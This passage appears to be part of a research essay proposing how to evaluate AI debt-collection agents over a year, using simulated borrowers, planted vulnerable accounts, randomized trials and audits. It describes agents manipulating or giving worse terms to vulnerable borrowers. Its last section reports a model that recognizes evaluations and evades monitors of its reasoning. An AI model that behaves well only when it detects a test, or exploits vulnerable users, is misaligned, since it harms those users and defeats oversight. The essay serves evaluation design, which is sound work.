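An audit published in June 2026 comes closer to a continuing relationship. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, analyzed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1 and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They sorted what users said into five states, such as inner distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven kinds, such as advice, a follow-up question or a referral elsewhere. Then they applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior to a reward that would explain it. The method gives each reply a in each state s a long-run value Q(s, a) and assumes that

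π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

where π(a | s) is the probability of that reply. If a follow-up question is worth one point more than advice, the chatbot asks a question about 2.7 times as often as it gives advice.

The GPT-4.1 data came from 110 people who talked to the model weekly for four weeks, with memory between sessions. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that the model asked a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. It increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere, and it seldom challenged what they said. The drift remained when Chu and colleagues held the mix of user states at its first-week level, so a change in what people brought up doesn't explain it. In a comparison the researchers treat as exploratory, people with higher scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness got fewer follow-up questions when something external had upset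 them.

A reward inferred in this way is not the one a company trained on. Many different rewards can produce the same replies, and Chu and colleagues say they cannot recover a training objective. Overall, the method also predicted replies in unseen conversations about as well as simple counts of which reply followed which state, though it did better in rare and safety-critical situations. A lender could start with the counts, recording for each month of the relationship how often the agent offers the cheapest plan, repeats the demand or asks a question when a borrower says she has lost income. If the agent offers the cheapest plan less often as it learns who will accept less, the counts will show the decline, provided the lender holds the mix of borrowers fixed.

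*Long-term Measurements*, the August 2026 paper by Google researchers that proposed using long-term measures in training, explains why so little evidence spans months. Controlled trials can isolate causes, but participants drop out and behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Logs of ordinary use capture more natural behavior, but they can't establish causes, and companies own most of them. Simulations put nobody at risk, but most cover only a few sessions. The paper recommends treating the model as an intervention, measuring what happens to the person, and combining the three approaches to cover one another's gaps.

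| Source | What it examines | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | A model's tactics toward a simulated user | Four turns |
| Tan and colleagues | Help with manipulating somebody else | One prompt or a short conversation |
| Chu and colleagues | A chatbot's habitual replies to real people | Four weeks for GPT-4.1 |
| *Long-term Measurements* | How to study effects on people | No new data; the longest controlled study it describes lasted 12 weeks |

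None of these methods covers a period of a year, money owed, or an agent that controls the terms. The program proposed below combines them with the experiments on recommenders and debt collection, but nobody has run it as a whole.

### Before release: a simulated year

The developer would begin by simulating borrowers over twelve months. DebtBench offers a way to give them personalities, and DECODE offers a way to make contact in March still affect a borrower in June. Ordinary code should track each borrower's wages, rent, other debts and balance, and a language model should only write what she says. Otherwise, the model playing Dana may write replies in August that ignore the work hours she lost in January, or have her make a payment she can't afford because the conversation seems to call for it.

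Evaluations also need to treat dates carefully. *Long-term Measurements* points out that ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while the same ten spread over ten weekly sessions suggest a more serious problem. It adds that language models often reason badly about elapsed time. A borrower who says three times in one call that money is tight is in a different position from one who says it in March, June and September. An agent that treats the two alike will miss lasting hardship, and this is harmful even if the agent manipulates nobody.

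Each simulated borrower should then live through the same year under different agents, one trained or instructed to maximize payments over a month or two and another to maximize them over twelve months. In each run, she falls ill in the same week and her car breaks down on the same day. Repeating the year, which is impossible in a trial with real people, makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose, with invented figures, that unpaid rent varies among borrowers with a standard deviation of $800, and that the long-horizon agent adds $100 to it on average. Two separate groups would need about 1,000 borrowers each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the same borrowers go through both versions and the paired results correlate at 0.9, about 100 borrowers are enough.

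The tester should also run each finished agent, without retraining it, on a copy of the borrower whose habits cannot change. In the earlier example where nobody leaves, an agent with a two-month horizon deals honestly and one with a twelve-month horizon applies pressure. They would collect these amounts over the year.

| Agent's horizon | Borrower can become compliant | Borrower cannot |
|---|---|---|
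| Two months | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Twelve months | $1,380 | $720 |

Only the long-horizon agent's takings collapse when the borrower can't change. Real results would be less clear-cut, and such a collapse would not prove wrongdoing, because an agent that taught Dana to budget would also collect less from a borrower who couldn't learn. But the tester can use it to decide which accounts to read and which change in the borrower to look for.

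The tester can also make smaller changes in the same simulation, such as moving the borrower's payday, as in the test of the seven o'clock warning, or giving her an offer of refinancing to see whether the agent becomes kinder. The tester can vary whether she replies to the first message or the fifth, to find out whether a fee waiver depends on hardship or on obedience. Each test changes only one fact, so a difference in treatment is easier to interpret than a judge's opinion of the agent's wording.

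### Planting the people most at risk

Models trained on user feedback have learned to mistreat only a vulnerable 2% of users. To find one such person in a random sample, an auditor needs enough accounts n that

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95,

which gives n = 149 for a 95% chance of including even one. If the agent mistreats only half of the vulnerable borrowers, the number rises to 299. One case proves little in any event. For a 95% chance of including at least 30 vulnerable borrowers, enough to look for a pattern, the auditor would have to read nearly 2,000 accounts.

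Testers should include vulnerable borrowers in the simulation, ideally by creating pairs of borrowers with identical finances. One borrower in each pair asks for the interest rate and compares the plans, while the other apologizes for every delay, answers at two in the morning and accepts the first offer. The second borrower's signs of vulnerability should appear gradually in her conduct, because real accounts don't label people as easily led. If she ends the year with a worse plan than the first borrower, the agent has given her worse terms because of her temperament. Some differences in treatment would be legitimate, such as simpler explanations or an earlier hand-off to staff, so the tester should decide before the run which ones count as failures.

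Planting vulnerable test borrowers among a lender's customers shows how the agent treats such people, but not how many of them the lender has. It also can't prove that the agent is safe. If the agent mistreats none of 300 planted borrowers, it could still mistreat about one in a hundred people like them, or 20 people at a lender with 2,000 vulnerable customers.

### After release: a comparison with plain reminders

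Simulation can't show how much real borrowers change, so the lender should randomly assign a share of them to a plain service that sends fixed reminders, lists every plan and connects them to staff on request. Borrowers in this group would keep access to hardship relief. The comparison should run for at least a year and count every borrower in the group they were first assigned to, including those who default or stop answering. Otherwise the agent's group would be left mostly with people who tolerate it.

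Such a trial has to be large. In the Chinese experiment, borrowers first called by AI missed 1.3 percentage points more of their installments a year later. If about half of all borrowers miss the payment, a lender would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,600 per group. Large lenders have enough accounts for either trial, but a credit union might have to pool its data with others that use the same agent.

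Measuring only payments would repeat the mistake made with the reminders, which reduced late fees but increased overdrafts. The trial should also measure outcomes that don't count toward the agent's score, and evaluators should consider how an agent could do well on each measure without serving the person well.

| Measure | How to collect it | How an agent could look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
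| Other debts and bills | Credit files, plus a survey on rent, utilities and loans from family | By steering people toward borrowing that no credit file records |
| Complaints | Include those sent to regulators and consumer groups | By waiving fees for whoever is about to complain |
| Ability to budget alone | At the start and end, borrowers compare two plans on paper without the agent | By coaching people for that one exercise |
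| Ease of leaving | Trained testers ask for a person, a pause in messages or a payoff figure | By treating well only those who ask as confidently as a tester does |

The budgeting exercise would measure lost ability, which the chatbot trials did not test. It could be simple. Dana might see a plan of 200 dollars a month for twelve months beside one of 130 dollars a month for twenty-two, and say which costs more and which she could keep up if her hours fell again. The first totals 2,400 dollars and the second 2,860. The evaluation should compare the change in borrowers' results over the year with the change in the reminder group, because some borrowers will be poor at arithmetic whatever the agent does.

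Small things, such as an agent's phrasing, can affect how easily a person leaves. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted one of its models to use fewer teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…", according to its release notes. Testers could try to end conversations with a lender's agent and count how often it gives a new reason to stay. They could also offer a random group of borrowers a one-step switch to plain reminders. If many switch, the contact that the lender describes as supportive was probably unwelcome. If few do, testers would need to interview the borrowers to find out whether they are content or fear losing the agent's favors.

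At the end of the year, borrowers should see the full record and judge it. Dana's record would include the plans she qualified for at each point and when the agent first mentioned them, the reasons for each waiver, and any pattern in the timing of messages. Her phone shows only what the agent sent, so the lender's system must also save the offers the agent considered but held back. Someone other than the agent should write the summary, because an agent that has learned what persuades Dana could use that knowledge to justify its conduct to her. She would then answer a specific question, such as whether she would have agreed in January to messages timed to arrive before she paid her rent.

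### Are simulated borrowers realistic enough?

*Long-term Measurements* raises three problems with using language models to simulate people. The models drift into implausible stories as simulations grow longer, and they can rely on stereotypes when a description mentions someone's background. They also can't reveal a kind of harm that resembles nothing in their training, and better prompting is unlikely to fix this.

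Simulated borrowers may not behave like real ones, so the best approach is to use simulation to find the agent's tactics and real accounts to measure them. If the agent learns to withhold waivers until a simulated borrower answers at once, an auditor can look for the same rule in live accounts. Testers may also not know how easily real borrowers change. They can run the simulated year with borrowers who barely change, change somewhat or change easily, and report how easily a borrower must change before the agent begins to exploit it. An agent that behaves well across the whole range has passed a stronger test than one tried on a single supposedly realistic borrower. Different models should play the borrower and the judge, so that they don't share every blind spot.

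### Does a long trial test a model that no longer exists?

Chu and colleagues published their audit of GPT-4.1 in June 2026, four months after OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI updated another model, GPT-5.3 Instant, twice in March. A lender that required a full year of results before each upgrade would never upgrade, and its borrowers would be left with a worse agent.

Much of what creates the influence incentive can stay the same when a lender replaces the model that writes the messages, including the reward, the time horizon, the menu of concessions and the borrower's record. The trial can therefore assign people to the agent service, in whatever version is current, and keep the reminder group constant. The lender would first test each new version on the same planted accounts as the previous one, which takes computing time instead of months. A year later, the lender can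 check which early results predicted later harm and drop those that didn't.

This arrangement doesn't show which version caused an effect that appears in month ten. If that matters, the lender can stagger an upgrade, moving randomly chosen borrowers to the new version in spring and the rest in summer. Finding harm would still be reason enough to change the reward or stop the service, even without knowing which version caused it.

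### Can the user's approval be trusted?

When a tester asks for the user's judgment, the agent may already have shaped it, as the system did with Bob and the conspiracy theories. After a year with a friendly agent, Dana might read that it had timed messages to her payday and still say that the agent was only trying to help.

Testers can measure this effect by showing the same anonymous record to borrowers who had dealt with the agent and to borrowers from the reminder group, then asking whether they approve of it. Because borrowers were assigned to the groups at random, a difference in their verdicts must come largely from their experience during the year. If 70% of the agent's borrowers and 45% of the others approved (invented figures), the agent has probably changed the standard by which people judge it. That standard could have changed because the agent's borrowers understood more, such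 as how a missed payment affects a credit file. Asking both groups to explain their verdicts would help testers tell whether this was the reason.

Borrowers can also state at the outset which methods they would accept, and a debt adviser who has never met the agent can judge the same record. These views will sometimes conflict, and Dana has no neutral view that could settle the matter. Even so, if she objects after a year of the agent's influence, that is strong evidence that it didn't behave well, whereas her approval would be only weak evidence that it did.

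### Who gets to see the logs?

Outsiders have little data for evaluating such an agent. The audit of companion apps began with 553 conversations that users had donated, and only 145 remained after the researchers removed role-play and very short exchanges. Donors choose what to share, and the people an agent has harmed most may be too ashamed of their debts to share anything. Donated chats would also not show the plans that the lender's agent never offered.

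Regulators can demand such records, as they did from loan servicers and insurers, and an outside auditor could run an agreed set of comparisons inside the lender's own systems and take away only the totals. Chu and colleagues likewise released aggregate results and kept the raw conversations private. They warn that findings like theirs could help someone target vulnerable users, which is another reason not to publish details of what works on whom. Privacy techniques that add random noise to totals can hide what happened to a vulnerable group of a few dozen, even if the noise hardly affects the results for 100,000 accounts. The auditor may therefore need exact figures for that group, under a duty of confidentiality.

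A lender that considers its payment strategy a trade secret could keep it secret and still publish whether borrowers with the same finances got the same plans.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a simulated borrower from a real one may behave well only with the simulated one. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these findings from the company's system card. OpenAI also found that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Greater awareness of tests makes such an improvement harder to interpret, though it doesn't show that the improvement is false.

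Dana's agent might easily spot a simulated account. The simulated borrower might write in complete sentences, lose her job on the first of the month and never send a blurred photo of a payslip. Testers can check for this problem by training a simple classifier to distinguish simulated accounts from real ones. If the classifier succeeds, the agent could too. It is also worth reading the agent's reasoning for mentions of a test, but finding none would not be reassuring if the model can evade such monitoring.

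A better method starts from real accounts. The lender can copy one at month nine, change a single fact such as the payday, and record what the agent would send next without sending it. The rest of the copy is real, including nine months of awkward messages, so the agent has few clues that it is being tested. The lender has to protect the borrower's data, and the method covers only the next step, because a real person can't respond to a message she never received. The auditor can also compare real borrowers who are paid on Wednesday with those paid on Friday. If the warnings follow their paydays, the auditor has found the pattern without staging a test.

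The randomized comparison after release is less exposed to this problem because every borrower in it is real. An agent that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would have to treat its customers well for a year. The problem is also smaller where a separate engine sets the terms, because a statistical model that has learned how long Dana will hold out can't recognize that it is being tested. It may still behave differently on simulated data that doesn't resemble its own records.
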